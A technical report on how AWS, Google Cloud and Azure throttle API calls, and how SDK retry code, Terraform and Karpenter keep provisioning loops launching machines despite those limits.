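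The change also gave deletions and writes the same rate, so one principal can no longer delete resources much faster than another creates them. The old limits allowed 15,000 deletions an hour, 12.5 times as many as writes.

The old limits were looser in practice because they applied separately to each instance of Resource Manager. Every region has several instances, so a customer whose calls reached different ones could make more than 1,200 writes. Microsoft gives this inconsistency as its reason for counting by region instead.

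A script that makes two writes per machine probably gains less than the 30-fold increase. The old limit allowed it to create 600 machines an hour through one instance of Resource Manager. The new one would allow 18,000, but the network provider allows only 12,000 interfaces an hour. If the network provider's limit was the same before 2024, the script can now create 20 times as many machines as before, and that limit has replaced Resource Manager's as the tighter one.

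Microsoft is gradually moving customers to the new throttling system, and they cannot opt out. They can tell which system they are on from Azure's responses. Under the new system, the count of remaining calls is per minute instead of per hour, and the wait after a refused call is at most one minute instead of five.

Azure Service Operator's *ARM Throttling*, from the manual for a tool that manages Azure resources from Kubernetes, correctly gives Resource Manager's new limit as 10 writes a second with bursts of 200. But its worked examples assume 6,000 writes an hour, a sixth of that rate. In one example, 2,000 resources that each need a write every five minutes produce 24,000 writes an hour, and the manual describes throttling as very likely. That is only 6.7 writes a second, which the published limit allows if the tool spreads the writes out. If all the resources were network resources,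 however, the rate would be twice the network provider's limit.

The compute provider's limits changed earlier. In August 2023, Microsoft's *Introducing new compute throttling policies* (KanikaS, 2023) announced that token buckets, refilled once a minute, would replace a mixture of limits over different periods. In its example, the bucket for updating a virtual machine holds 12 tokens and gains 4 a minute. If a user has emptied the bucket and makes five calls in the next minute, four are accepted and one is refused.

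Azure's compute provider has one limit for each resource and another for the whole subscription in each region. The resource limit stops a single busy machine from using up the subscription's calls. It probably does little against a provisioning loop, because each new machine is a new resource and presumably starts with a full allowance of calls. The subscription limit, however, can slow the loop.

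### Retry-After

When Azure throttles a call, it returns status 429 and a Retry-After value, the number of seconds the caller should wait. Azure enforces this wait by rejecting any call that arrives too early and returning a new Retry-After value.

A long wait after a refusal can keep a loop's average write rate below the refill rate. Suppose a loop uses 200 write tokens at once, is refused, and waits before trying again. Its bucket is full after 20 seconds, so any tokens due after that are lost. If the loop waits 20 seconds or less each time, it loses no tokens and averages 10 writes a second. Waiting 60 seconds reduces that to 200 writes a minute, or 3.3 a second. A loop that paces itself at 10 writes a second is never refused and makes three times as many writes. Microsoft does not explain how Azure chooses the wait, so it is unclear how often loops lose writes this way.

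It is also unclear whether the new wait is the time left from the first wait or a full wait that restarts with each early call. A loop that never pauses would get through once the first wait ended in the former case, but never in the latter. Microsoft's 2024 announcement fits the first reading better. It says a caller who has emptied the write bucket "can continue making 10 API requests per second" and mentions no penalty for failed calls. Retry-After is not a reliable way for a customer to stop a loop.

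Azure can return a 429 even when the caller is within its limits. Some resource providers do so when other customers' work overloads them. The network provider also returns a 429, with the code RetryableErrorDueToAnotherOperation, when another operation has locked the resource. A script that creates machines in parallel on the same network could get this error.

A script can also avoid refusals by reading the headers in Azure's responses. Resource Manager returns the number of writes remaining after each write and the number of reads remaining after each read. The compute provider adds headers for its own limits, and one call may fall under several of them. KanikaS advises against writing code that depends on the names of these limits, because the names may change.

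### How Azure counts a scale set

A virtual machine scale set is a group of machines that a customer creates and resizes as a unit. At the first layer, each request takes one token regardless of the group's size, so creating a scale set of 500 machines uses one of the caller's 200 writes. Creating the same machines one at a time, each with its own network interface, would take 1,000 writes.

The compute provider may count differently. The 2023 announcement covers scale sets and describes the limits as numbers of API requests, which suggests that one request counts once whatever its size. But it gives no example of a scale set request, and EC2 counts both the call and the machines in it, so the compute provider might too.

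A loop gains little over time by switching to scale sets if their network interfaces count toward the network provider's 1,000 writes. If they don't count, switching avoids the limit that would otherwise slow the loop most, and the processor quota may be the only limit on the number of machines.

### The three clouds compared

The table shows the limits a loop can meet when it launches machines, with each cloud's published defaults.

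| Limit | What it counts | Scope | Response to a refused call |
|---|---|---|---|
| EC2 request bucket | Launch calls: 5, then 2 a second | Account and Region | 503, RequestLimitExceeded |
| EC2 machine bucket | Machines requested: 1,000, then 2 a second | Account and Region | 503, RequestLimitExceeded |
| Google write quota | Units per minute: 6 for a single launch or a bulk insert | Project and region | 403, rateLimitExceeded |
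| Google concurrent operation limit | Unfinished operations: 500 for most types, a separate default for launches | Project and region | 403, rateLimitExceeded, with a more specific code in the details |
| Azure Resource Manager | Writes: 200, then 10 a second | Subscription, region and principal, with a limit 15 times higher for all principals together | 429, Retry-After |
| Azure network provider | Writes and deletions: 1,000 per five minutes | Subscription and region, possibly also principal | 429, Retry-After |
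| Azure compute provider | Compute calls, with a refill each minute | Each resource, and each subscription and region | 429, Retry-After |

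## How retry and backoff code turns a refusal into a wait

Most scripts call EC2 through a software development kit (SDK), a library that AWS supplies for a programming language such as Python or Java. When EC2 refuses a call because calls are arriving too fast, the SDK normally sends it again before returning any error to the script.

### One refused launch

Suppose a script asks for one machine when EC2's request bucket for launches is empty. EC2 answers with status 503 and the code RequestLimitExceeded. AWS's *Retry behavior* sets out what the SDK does next:

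1. It classifies the error as throttling, transient (a brief fault, such as a dropped connection) or non-retryable. RequestLimitExceeded is on the throttling list.
2. It checks how many attempts it has made. The default maximum is three, including the first. At the maximum, it returns the error to the script.
3. It checks the retry quota, a budget of tokens inside the client software. If the budget is empty, it returns the error.
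4. It calculates a wait.
5. It waits, then sends the launch call again.

If any attempt succeeds, the script receives the new machine's identifier, just as it would have without the refusal.

The SDK classifies an error by its code and uses the HTTP status only when it doesn't recognize the code. It therefore also retries throttled calls to AWS's container service, even though those calls return a status of 400.

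The SDK also doesn't retry most resource quota errors. InstanceLimitExceeded, EC2's code for too many machines, is on neither list of retryable codes, so the SDK returns it to the script at once as long as it arrives with a client-error status.

### How long the SDK waits

For a throttling error, the wait before each retry is

wait = random(0, 1) × min(20 s, 1 s × 2^n)

where n is 0 for the first retry, 1 for the second, and so on. The doubling is called backoff. The random factor is called jitter.

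The first retry comes after 0 to 1 second, and the second after another 0 to 2 seconds. With three attempts, the two waits therefore total 1.5 seconds on average and 3 seconds at most. The 20-second cap on each wait matters only to customers who raise the maximum number of attempts. With ten attempts, the longest possible waits are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds and then 20 seconds four times, so a single launch can spend up to 111 seconds waiting between attempts.

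Even the default of two retries is often enough. EC2 adds two launch tokens to the bucket once a second. Suppose the refusal comes at a random moment between refills and nobody else is using the bucket. If the next refill is R seconds away, both retries come too early with probability R² / 4, which averages 1/12 for R between 0 and 1. So a client that is only slightly over the limit gets its machine about eleven times in twelve.

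Jitter randomizes how long each client waits before retrying, so clients that EC2 refused together don't all return together. If 40 workers share an account and EC2 refuses them all at once, a fixed one-second wait would bring all 40 back at the same time, while jitter spreads their retries over the whole second. EC2 still adds only two new tokens in that second, so jitter smooths the load on AWS's servers without getting the workers more machines.

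Some AWS services include a suggested wait in the error response. The SDK follows the suggestion if it is between the wait the SDK has calculated and five seconds more, and otherwise uses the nearer of those two limits, so a suggestion cannot delay a client for more than 25 seconds.

### The speed limit stays, but the stop goes

The provider sets the bucket size B and the refill rate r, and customer code cannot change them. The provider accepts at most B + r × t calls in time t, however often a client retries. Retries therefore cannot make a loop launch machines faster than the call limit allows.

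Retry and backoff code changes what happens at the first refusal. Without it, a loop may crash at the first error. Suppose such a loop attempts a launches per second, and EC2's request bucket starts with B tokens and refills at r tokens per second, with a greater than r. The bucket loses a − r tokens each second, so it runs out after B / (a − r) seconds. By then EC2 has accepted a × B / (a − r) launches. With EC2's values of B = 5 and r = 2, a loop that attempts ten launches a second starts about six machines before it crashes. The faster the loop, the closer its total is to B.

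If the same loop has retry code that keeps trying until each launch succeeds, its total becomes B + r × t, or 1,205 machines after ten minutes, and grows by two a second until it reaches a resource quota or a person stops it. The refill rate is the same in both cases. The loop without retry code stopped at six machines because it crashed, and the retry code prevents that crash.

The script crashed because its author hadn't planned for a refused call, not because of the call limit itself. Most authors don't have to plan for this, because the SDK handles refused calls by default.

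The SDK's three attempts don't always prevent the crash. If a script sends 100 launch calls at once, EC2 accepts five. The SDK's retries last at most three seconds, and the bucket gains about six tokens in that time, so roughly 11 launches succeed and the script receives 89 errors. A loop this far over the limit continues only if its own code catches the errors and tries again, or if someone has raised the maximum number of attempts.

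The effect of backoff also depends on whether a loop works on one launch at a time. Brooker (2022), an engineer at AWS, makes this point about overloaded services in general in *What is Backoff For?*, which separates first tries from retries. A client that finishes one task before starting the next slows down when it backs off, because each wait also delays its next first try. Code that starts a new thread for every task keeps producing first tries at the same rate while earlier tasks wait. In Brooker's simulation of a long overload, backoff had almost no effect on the extra traffic from an unlimited number of clients, but it reduced both retries and first tries when a limited number of clients worked on one task at a time.

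When throttled, a provisioning loop that launches machines in parallel builds up a backlog of launches waiting to retry. If the loop allows ten attempts per launch, some of these could still create machines almost two minutes after the loop stops ordering new ones. Ending the process clears the backlog, but correcting the loop's exit condition does not.

### The retry quota

The SDK's retry quota is a token bucket on the customer's side. It starts with 500 tokens, and each retry after a throttling error removes 5. If the retry succeeds, the SDK returns those tokens. A call that succeeds on its first attempt adds one token, up to the maximum of 500.

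A launch that fails all three attempts uses ten tokens, so 50 such launches in a row empty the quota. A loop that makes one launch at a time spends about 75 seconds waiting over those 50 launches.

Occasional refusals don't drain it. Let p be the chance that EC2 refuses any one attempt. A launch gains the quota one token if its first attempt succeeds and breaks even if its first retry succeeds. It loses five tokens if only the second retry succeeds and ten if all three attempts fail. The gains and losses balance when

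1 − p = 5 × p² × (1 − p) + 10 × p³

which gives a p of about 0.32. AWS also puts the threshold for throttling errors at about 32%. Above that rate of refusal the quota shrinks, and below it the quota stays close to full.

An empty quota blocks only retries, so it doesn't stop a runaway loop that sends new requests. AWS writes that the quota "never delays or blocks the initial request". Once the quota is empty, the SDK makes one attempt and, if that fails, returns the error immediately. If the script has an outer "while" loop that catches the error and orders a machine again, the SDK treats the new order as a first attempt, which needs no token.

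Such a loop may even call EC2 more often once the quota is empty. While the quota has tokens, the SDK spreads three attempts over an average of 1.5 seconds, or about two a second. After it runs out, a script with no wait in its outer loop calls as fast as EC2 can answer. If each refusal takes 50 milliseconds, that is 20 attempts a second, of which EC2 still accepts only two.

AWS has closed this gap for four operations that programs typically call in a tight loop to ask for new work, such as reading from a message queue. For these operations, the SDK still waits before returning an error when the quota is empty. RunInstances, the EC2 launch call, is not one of them.

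Retry quotas usually don't restrict first attempts. *Modeling Token Buckets in PlusCal and TLA+*, a 2026 blog post, describes a retry token bucket in which a new request needs no token. The alternative is a circuit breaker, which stops all calls to a service once too many have failed and so could stop a provisioning loop. But Brooker (2022), in *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers*, warns that client-side breakers may make partial outages worse, because they also block calls that would have succeeded. The retry quota protects services from floods of retries and was never meant to limit how much a customer orders.

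The quota also typically covers only a single client object inside one program, and separate processes and computers don't share it. A shell script that runs AWS's command-line tool once per machine starts a new process each time, presumably with a full 500 tokens. With three attempts per launch, each process can use at most ten of them, so the quota never runs out. When Brooker simulated the same traffic divided among 1,000 clients instead of 10, each client used up its tokens too slowly, and the system behaved much as if it had no retry quota.

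### Standard, adaptive and legacy modes

AWS's SDKs have three retry modes. The steps above describe standard mode.

| Mode | Default attempts | Retry quota | Can delay a first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3 | Yes | No |
| Adaptive | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Legacy | Varies, 5 in Python | Varies by SDK | No |

Adaptive mode adds a rate limiter inside the client. When AWS throttles a call, the limiter slows all of the client's requests, including first attempts. It therefore also slows an outer "while" loop, which the retry quota does not. AWS recommends the mode for programs that call a single operation at high volume, such as batch processors and AI workloads.

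Adaptive mode brings a loop's calling rate closer to what EC2 will accept but doesn't stop the loop, which gets about as many machines with fewer refusals. An alarm that counts refusals may therefore alert people to the loop later. The mode's rate limiter also covers every call from the same client, so throttled launches can slow the calls that read or delete machines. AWS doesn't recommend adaptive mode as a general default, and its Python SDK guide *Retries* calls the mode experimental.

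Legacy mode, the older behavior, differs between languages. In Python it makes five attempts. The Python guide doesn't list RequestLimitExceeded among the error codes for legacy mode, but it lists status 503 as retryable, so the SDK still retries a refused EC2 launch.

A customer can turn off the SDK's retries in any mode by setting the maximum number of attempts to 1 in AWS's configuration file. The first refusal then goes straight to the script. In Python, however, `max_attempts` counts only retries when it is set in the program's own code, so a value of 1 there allows two attempts.

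### The new defaults of November 2026

AWS has recently made standard mode the default across its SDKs. It first planned the switch for July 31, 2025, according to an earlier announcement, but postponed it. In May 2026 it let customers opt in to a revised standard mode, and on November 10, 2026, it made that mode the default and removed the opt-in. Availability still varies by SDK, and each SDK has a minimum version for the new behavior, so a script running on an older version keeps the old defaults.

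For throttled launches, the main changes are these:

- The SDKs for Java, Python, Ruby, PHP and C++ move from legacy to standard mode. AWS lists its command-line tool with them, although the tool's own manual gives standard as the existing default for version 2 and legacy only for version 1.
- The wait after a throttling error now starts from one second in every language. Previously the starting value ranged from 10 milliseconds to one second.
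- Retries after transient errors now cost 14 quota tokens instead of 5. Retries after throttling errors cost 5.

A Python script with no retry settings now gets three attempts instead of five, along with a retry quota. AWS warns customers that they may see more errors as a result. This makes a runaway loop slightly more likely to stop, because a refusal is more likely to reach the script and end it. But customers can restore legacy mode with one setting, and a script with an outer loop doesn't need the SDK's retries to keep going.

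### Google's and Azure's libraries

Google's open-source Go library for Compute Engine leaves it to the script to retry a refused launch. The library sets a ten-minute timeout and no automatic retry on calls that launch machines, singly or in bulk, and on calls that start, stop or delete them. It does retry calls that read or list machines, but only after status 503 or 504, with waits that start at a tenth of a second and grow by 30% each time. Compute Engine reports an exceeded rate quota with status 403, so the library doesn't retry any of these calls when they exceed a rate quota.

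Libraries for other languages probably behave the same way, though each could differ. Google Cloud says that in its Java libraries, the team running each service chooses the retry settings for each call. Most of its C++ libraries retry only the error UNAVAILABLE, which corresponds to status 503, according to *Retry Policies in the C++ Client Libraries*.

Google's *Automatic retry configuration* gives a general rule that clients should not automatically repeat requests if doing so would cause unintended changes. For example, a second launch call can create a second machine. The rule is cautious for a throttled launch, because a refused call creates nothing. It makes more sense after a timeout, when the machine may exist even though the response never arrived.

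AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, an article on how Amazon builds its own services, classifies calls with side effects as unsafe to retry unless they are idempotent. It gives RunInstances as an example of a call that customers can make idempotent by attaching a token. The token doesn't prevent duplicate instances if an outer loop responds to a timeout by placing a new order.

So a simple script is more likely to stop at its first refusal on Google Cloud than on AWS. But Google Cloud's guide to Compute Engine tells developers to add retries themselves: "Always make your calls in a retry loop with exponential backoff". It advises leaving enough time between retries for the quota to refill, which usually takes up to a minute.

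AWS's default waits would be too short for Google Cloud's per-minute quotas. A project that uses up its quota 15 seconds into a minute has to wait 45 seconds, but the waits between three attempts under AWS's formula total three seconds at most. Reaching 45 seconds would take about eight retries on average. Someone who copies AWS-style retry code to Google Cloud will see many launches fail until they raise the number of attempts. After that, the loop resumes at the start of every minute.

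According to Google Cloud's *Retry strategy*, Google's libraries for calling generative AI models retry rate-limit errors by default, up to four times in Python. A program that uses a Google model to decide what to do and then launches machines on Compute Engine can therefore recover when the model service refuses a request but still crash when Compute Engine refuses one.

Microsoft's libraries for Azure, like AWS's, have generally retried requests that return status 429 a few times by default. The Azure libraries have generally waited for the time specified by the response's Retry-After value. A loop that waits that long will usually succeed on its next attempt, unless other callers have used up the subscription's shared limit.

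### Retries inside retries

A launch call often passes through several layers of software, each with its own retry code. A script may run a deployment tool such as Terraform, which calls the SDK, which calls EC2. If the script, the tool and the SDK each make three attempts, a request for one machine can produce 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls to EC2.

In its article on retries, AWS does the same calculation for five layers and finds that the load on a failing database rises 243-fold. (AWS describes this as three retries per layer, but 243 is 3^5, which means three tries per layer, including the first.) For control-plane calls that use few resources, AWS recommends retrying at a single point. Its reliability guidance, *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls*, also lists retrying at several layers as a common mistake.

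AWS is concerned about the load on its services, but for a provisioning loop the more important effect is that a refusal becomes much less likely to reach anyone. If EC2 refuses 90% of attempts at random, three attempts all fail 73% of the time, but 27 attempts all fail only 6% of the time. Real refusals come in clusters, so long runs of them are more common than this, but every layer still adds time for the bucket to refill. If all three layers wait according to the SDK's formula, the 27 attempts take about 20 seconds on average, during which the launch bucket gains about 39 tokens.

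Layered retries also weaken the retry quota. When the tool or the script tries again, the SDK counts it as a new first attempt. Of the 27 calls, nine are first attempts that use no tokens, and the other 18 use 90 tokens. The quota runs out during the sixth such order, but each later order still results in nine calls.

AWS's help page on RequestLimitExceeded errors during launches contains an example of this kind of nesting. AWS suggests retries and backoff to "work around this issue" and supplies a script in PowerShell, a Windows scripting language. The script requests 50 machines and, if the call fails, waits 25 seconds before trying again, up to five attempts in all. AWS also notes that the underlying SDK already retries by default. If the SDK makes three attempts for each of the script's five, one request for 50 machines can produce 15 calls.

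The script catches every kind of error, so it also waits and retries when the account has reached its resource quota. Another sample on the page spaces out its launches instead. According to its comment, it launches 50 machines in batches of ten, but its counter runs from 0 to 5, so it launches six batches, or 60 machines. The mistake is small, but it shows how easily a launch script can overshoot. A call limit does little to prevent this, because the batches are well within EC2's limits.

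### Why ordinary scripts need retries

Most refused calls probably come from legitimate work. A deployment script that requests 20 machines in quick succession, one per call, exceeds EC2's burst limit of five. If it retries, it has all 20 after about eight seconds, but if it crashes, it leaves five or six machines that cost money and may be useless without the rest. Because EC2 counts calls across a whole account, even a script's first call can be refused if a colleague's job has just used up the shared allowance.

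Throttling can disrupt software that handles it badly. GitLab runs customers' software tests on Google Cloud machines. *Investigate and possibly improve response to GCP API rate limiting* describes an older incident in which GitLab had its read quota cut to 2,000 calls per 100 seconds. GitLab expected its throughput to fall to 20% of the previous level at worst, but the number of running jobs fell below 10%. GitLab suspected that the tool it used to create machines wasn't backing off properly.

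Retries can even prevent unwanted machines. The faulty script from the earlier sections orders another machine whenever a describe call fails. If EC2 throttles the describe call and the SDK retries it without first returning the error to the script, the script may find its machine and exit.

AWS says in a blog post that call limits protect customers from misconfigured code, but in the same post it says that "every API call should implement retry". The limits can still protect customers if the retries eventually run out, and AWS recommends a maximum number of them. But that maximum applies to each call, so a loop that gives up on one machine and orders the next starts counting again from zero.

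## Deployment tools and autoscalers that keep asking

Many customers use a declarative tool instead of writing their own launch loops. The user states how many machines should exist, and the tool makes calls until that many do. Terraform, made by HashiCorp, does this each time someone runs it. Karpenter does it continuously for clusters managed with Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines.

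Each pass, known as reconciliation, has three steps:

1. The tool finds out how many machines exist (A).
2. It compares A with the target (D).
3. It requests D − A machines, or deletes some if there are too many.

If the target is 50 machines and EC2 rejects 20 of the launches, the next pass counts 30 machines and requests 20 more. A rejection therefore delays reaching the target but does not cancel it.

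The target also gives the loop a stopping point. A declarative tool stops at 50 machines however often it runs, while the faulty script from the earlier sections has no target and orders machines indefinitely. The limit holds only if the target is right and the tool counts the machines correctly.

The script wrongly treated a new machine as missing because EC2 could not find it yet. HashiCorp's *Retries and Waiters*, a guide for developers of Terraform's AWS plugin, covers this case. If Terraform has just created a resource and a read returns "not found", the plugin should repeat the read, typically for up to two minutes. If the resource is older, the plugin removes it from Terraform's records, so the next run creates a replacement. A false "not found" for an older machine could thus leave an extra machine that Terraform no longer tracks.

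### How long Terraform keeps trying

The plugin calls EC2 through AWS's SDK for the Go programming language, but it raises the usual limit of three attempts to 25, which HashiCorp says amounts to roughly an hour of retries. The guide calls the number "very high" and dates it to before the plugin had its own codebase.

An hour is possible only if the waits can grow well beyond the SDK's usual cap of 20 seconds. The 25 attempts include the first, judging by the error message "exceeded maximum number of attempts, 25" in HashiCorp's *Connection reset by peer with Terraform AWS provider 5.65 and 5.66*. Under the previous section's backoff formula, the 24 waits between them would total about 205 seconds on average and 411 at most.

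The plugin actually uses the backoff of an older Go SDK, whose code is in AWS's *default_retryer.go*. After a throttling error, the wait is

wait = random(0.5, 1) × 2^n seconds

where n is 0 for the first retry. If the result is more than 300 seconds, the SDK picks a random wait between 150 and 300 seconds instead. The first nine waits total a little over six minutes on average, and each of the other 15 lasts at least two and a half minutes.

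| Retry settings | Average total wait | Longest total wait |
|---|---|---|
| AWS's standard mode, 3 attempts | 1.5 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 25 attempts with a 20-second cap | 205 seconds | 411 seconds |
| Terraform's AWS plugin, 25 attempts | 63 minutes | 84 minutes |

For a time, parts of the plugin used the shorter waits. HashiCorp moved the plugin to AWS's newer Go SDK one AWS service at a time, and the newer SDK brought its own defaults. HashiCorp's *Releases* lists three changes, all made in the spring of 2024, that restored the old behavior:

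- Version 5.42.0 turned off the SDK's retry quota.
- Version 5.45.0 raised the longest wait to 300 seconds.
- Version 5.49.0 brought back the older backoff formula.

The plugin has since reached version 6.53.0. Unless a later release changed these settings, the hour still applies. AWS's new SDK defaults of November 2026 probably don't shorten it, because the plugin sets its own number of attempts and wait times.

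Terraform retries so many times that a call limit will rarely end a run. EC2's launch bucket gains about 7,500 tokens in 63 minutes, and the launch needs only one to be available when it retries.

HashiCorp cut retries to ten, which take about 30 seconds, for certain network errors that retrying rarely fixes. It still allows the full 25 attempts for throttling errors.

Some operations can last even longer because the guide tells contributors to add an outer retry loop, usually limited to two minutes, around calls that may fail until a recent change has spread through AWS. If that time runs out while the SDK is still retrying a throttled call, the plugin makes the call again, presumably with another 25 attempts.

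When a launch runs out of attempts, Terraform reports an error and keeps a record of the machines it has created. If a person or an automated pipeline then runs Terraform again, it requests only the missing machines.

### Why Terraform dropped the retry quota

HashiCorp turned off the SDK's 500-token retry quota because it made Terraform give up too quickly.

The plugin contributor ewbankkit (2024) wrote in *Investigate AWS SDK for Go v2 default retry configuration* that users had reported frequent failures with the message "retry quota exceeded, 0 available, 5 requested" after HashiCorp moved some services to the newer SDK. The older SDK had counted retries separately for each request, while the newer one applied one shared retry quota to all requests from the same client.

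Terraform could easily empty that quota. Ten throttled launches with 24 retries each, at 5 tokens per retry, would need 1,200 tokens. The quota could run out long before any launch had used its 25 attempts, and every other throttled call from that client would then fail without a retry.

GitHub's *CHANGELOG.md* (2024), which records changes to a library the plugin uses, lists a February 2024 fix that gave each client its own retry code. Before then, clients may have shared retries, so that throttling in one AWS service could use up the retries for another.

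Adaptive mode only partly solved the problem, because it slows requests but still returns an error when the retry quota is empty. A much larger quota seemed to work. After talking to AWS's Go SDK team, HashiCorp turned the quota off by default and kept the limit of 25 attempts.

Turning the quota off helped most customers, because fewer deployments would fail halfway. But it also removed one of the few things that made a heavily throttled Terraform run stop early. Customers who want runs to stop early again can turn the quota back on by setting `token_bucket_rate_limiter_capacity`, or they can lower `max_retries`.

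### Ten launches at a time

Terraform builds a graph of which resources depend on others and works through it in parallel. By default it processes up to ten resources at once, according to HashiCorp's *Dependency Graph*. This cap is meant to avoid overloading the computer that runs Terraform, but it also limits how fast Terraform launches machines.

Terraform normally treats each EC2 machine as one resource and launches it with its own call. The machine occupies one of the ten slots until it is running, including any time Terraform spends waiting to retry. At 40 seconds per launch, Terraform launches the 15 machines a minute calculated in the first section. That is 0.25 a second, one-eighth of EC2's default limit.

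A single run therefore hits the launch limit mainly at the start. Terraform sends ten launches almost at once, EC2 accepts about five, and the bucket gains enough tokens for the rest in two or three seconds. After that, the ten slots are the tighter limit. Terraform needs about 33 minutes to create 500 machines, and it would take eight such simultaneous runs in the same account and Region to reach two launches a second.

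Users can raise the number of slots with the `-parallelism` flag. With 100 slots, the same run would attempt 2.5 launches a second, slightly more than EC2 allows. HashiCorp warns that a run that hits rate limits can take longer than it would with the default setting.

Part of the reason is the backoff formula. A launch that EC2 has rejected ten times waits between two and a half and five minutes, although the bucket gains a token every half second and can hold only five. Tokens that arrive while every slot is waiting are used by other callers or lost. If all ten slots are in waits this long, Terraform makes an attempt only about once every 22 seconds. Heavy throttling can therefore slow a Terraform run far below the call limit without making it stop retrying.

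### Karpenter's failed scale test

Kubernetes runs containers in groups called pods. A pod that doesn't fit on any existing machine stays pending. Karpenter checks what the pending pods need and creates a NodeClaim, which Karpenter's *NodeClaims* describes as a request for capacity. Each NodeClaim adds one machine if the launch succeeds.

A bug report on GitHub describes a test of Karpenter at large scale that failed because of throttling:

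1. More than 500 pods were pending, and Karpenter created NodeClaims for them.
2. Karpenter's batcher, the code that merges launch requests, combined 500 of these requests into a single CreateFleet call. The batcher sends a call when no new request has arrived for 35 milliseconds, when one second has passed, or when it has 1,000 requests.
3. EC2 refused the call with RequestLimitExceeded.
4. The batcher returned the same error to all 500 NodeClaims.
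5. The NodeClaims all retried on the same schedule, and EC2 throttled them again.
6. The cycle repeated until people deleted the NodeClaims by hand.

A copy of the batcher's code on Glama confirms the fourth step. If the CreateFleet call fails, a loop records the error once for every request in the batch. The bug report also notes that Karpenter did not limit its own call rate or retry the call inside the batcher. The AWS SDK normally retries a throttled call before returning an error, so each call had probably been throttled a few times before its error reached the NodeClaims.

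In this case, a call limit kept a provisioning loop from making progress. Karpenter continued to make calls, but the batch never got its machines.

### Why the retries never got through

EC2's published rules don't fully explain the stall. If EC2 counts only calls, one CreateFleet call needs one token, which the bucket should regain within a second. If it also counts machines, as it does for RunInstances, a call for 500 machines needs 500 tokens. At two tokens a second, an empty bucket takes 250 seconds to collect them. In both cases the call should eventually succeed if refused calls use no tokens and nobody else uses the bucket.

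One of those conditions may have failed. If refused calls use up tokens, repeated attempts could keep the bucket empty. Other launches in the same account could do the same. For example, if EC2 counts machines, and other software launches two machines a second with one call each, those launches take every new token, so the bucket never reaches 500 and the large call never succeeds. The bug report does not identify which limit EC2 applied, so the cause is uncertain.

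If EC2 treats such calls as all or nothing, a batch of 500 is more exposed to this than a simple script. The batch would get nothing until there were enough tokens for all of it, while the script can use each token as it arrives.

Jitter would spread out the 500 retries so that they no longer formed one large batch, and some would get through. But if the retries still arrived close enough together for the batcher to merge them, EC2 would receive another very large call.

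### The proposed fixes

The bug report proposes four changes:

| Change | Intended effect |
|---|---|
| Put a token bucket in front of CreateFleet | Karpenter stays below EC2's limit instead of reacting to refusals |
| Retry inside the batcher, two or three times, with jitter | One call retries instead of 500 NodeClaims |
| Limit batches to perhaps 100 or 200 machines | Fewer NodeClaims fail when EC2 refuses a call |
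| Mark RequestLimitExceeded as retryable | Karpenter can treat throttling differently from a lasting failure |

The limit involved determines which of these changes would have let the test succeed. The proposed waits inside the batcher start at 0.5, 1 and 2 seconds, which is long enough for a few call tokens to return but not for 500 machine tokens. Smaller batches would help more if EC2 counts machines, since a call for 100 machines needs only 50 seconds of refills. But they would also increase the number of calls, which makes a limit on calls easier to reach.

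The last change depends on a companion proposal, which would add randomized waits to the code that manages NodeClaims. The proposal would also keep Karpenter from marking a whole group of machines as unhealthy because of brief throttling. The bug report suggests classifying the problem as important in the long term. It is unclear whether Karpenter's maintainers have adopted any of the four changes.

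### When the target is wrong

The fixes would make Karpenter launch machines more reliably, whether or not the customer needs them. Suppose someone accidentally deploys 500 pods that each need their own machine. With the synchronized retries in the failed test, no new machines would have launched, so the mistake would not have increased the bill. With batches of 100 and a bucket that refills at two machine tokens a second, Karpenter could launch all 500 in a little over four minutes, even if the bucket started empty.

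HashiCorp made the same tradeoff when it turned off the retry quota. A loop gets through a call limit when it spaces out its retries and keeps trying, but retries that arrive together can block it completely. An engineer who removes the blockage also helps the loop reach mistaken targets. The fix is still right, because nobody can plan around a stall that depends on the chance timing of 500 retries.

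Autoscalers have another weakness because they calculate their own targets. w1t's *fix* (2026), a change proposed to Karpenter in April, addresses a counting error of this kind. Karpenter could create a NodeClaim, overlook it on the next pass because it was still pending, and create another for the same need. The proposal makes Karpenter count a NodeClaim as soon as it exists.

Throttling could make this error worse. If EC2 keeps throttling the launch calls for a NodeClaim, the NodeClaim stays pending longer and Karpenter has more passes in which to miss it. Once the calls succeed, Karpenter could launch machines for the duplicates too.

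A GitHub user describes another way for the count to go wrong. Karpenter sometimes replaces old machines by moving their pods elsewhere. If some pods cannot move, it may keep creating NodeClaims that those pods never use. The user presents "massive, uncontrolled scaling" as a risk, not as something that had happened.

Retry settings cannot correct a wrong target, but operators can cap the number of processors in a group of machines that Karpenter manages. The cap works like a resource quota inside the cluster, and it holds even if the pods, NodeClaims and retries all request more.

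### One account per cluster

Because all the clusters in an AWS account share its call limits, Karpenter advises customers with many clusters to spread them over several accounts.

Clusters make API calls even when they aren't growing. By default, Karpenter refreshes its information about subnets (sections of a customer's network) and machine images every minute for each template that describes the machines it may launch. EC2's default limit of 20 describe calls a second allows an account 1,200 subnet calls a minute. If each refresh takes one call, the account can support 1,200 templates across all its clusters in a Region.

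Software upgrades can change this figure even if no one adds a cluster. The Karpenter user chrisdoherty4 (2026) found that calls to list subnets had risen sevenfold, and calls to list security groups (sets of firewall rules) 3.5-fold. chrisdoherty4 traced the increases to an apparent fault introduced between versions 1.8.1 and 1.10, though they had at first looked like the effect of a code change under test. A sevenfold rise would cut the 1,200 templates to about 170.

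Customers can also make Karpenter refresh less often. Lengthening the interval from one minute to five cuts these calls by about 80%, but Karpenter may then act on outdated information. Its manual recommends this only as a temporary workaround.

Separate accounts keep a runaway cluster from using up the others' launch allowance, but they also raise the combined launch rate when the same mistake reaches every cluster, for example through a shared configuration file. Under EC2's default limit for single launches, ten clusters sharing an account could launch a total of two machines a second, compared with 20 a second if they had one account each.

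### Getting around a throttled autoscaler

People can also get around a throttled autoscaler by hand. During an AWS fault, the software security company Cycode reported that API rate limiting was delaying its creation of infrastructure. To get its pods running, Cycode temporarily enlarged a managed node group, a set of machines whose size AWS maintains for a Kubernetes cluster.

AWS runs these groups through its Auto Scaling service, which has its own call limit. Cycode's workaround may have succeeded for that reason, although its incident notes don't identify which calls AWS was throttling. Software with permission to resize such a group could use the same workaround without waiting for a person.

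## How many machines a loop can start under the limits

Apart from processor quotas and throttling, AWS sets no hard limit on scripted launches, according to an answer on AWS re:Post, its public forum. To isolate the effect of throttling, suppose the account has no resource quota, AWS never runs out of machines, and nobody else in the account is launching anything. Also suppose the loop starts with full token buckets and retries often enough to use every token.

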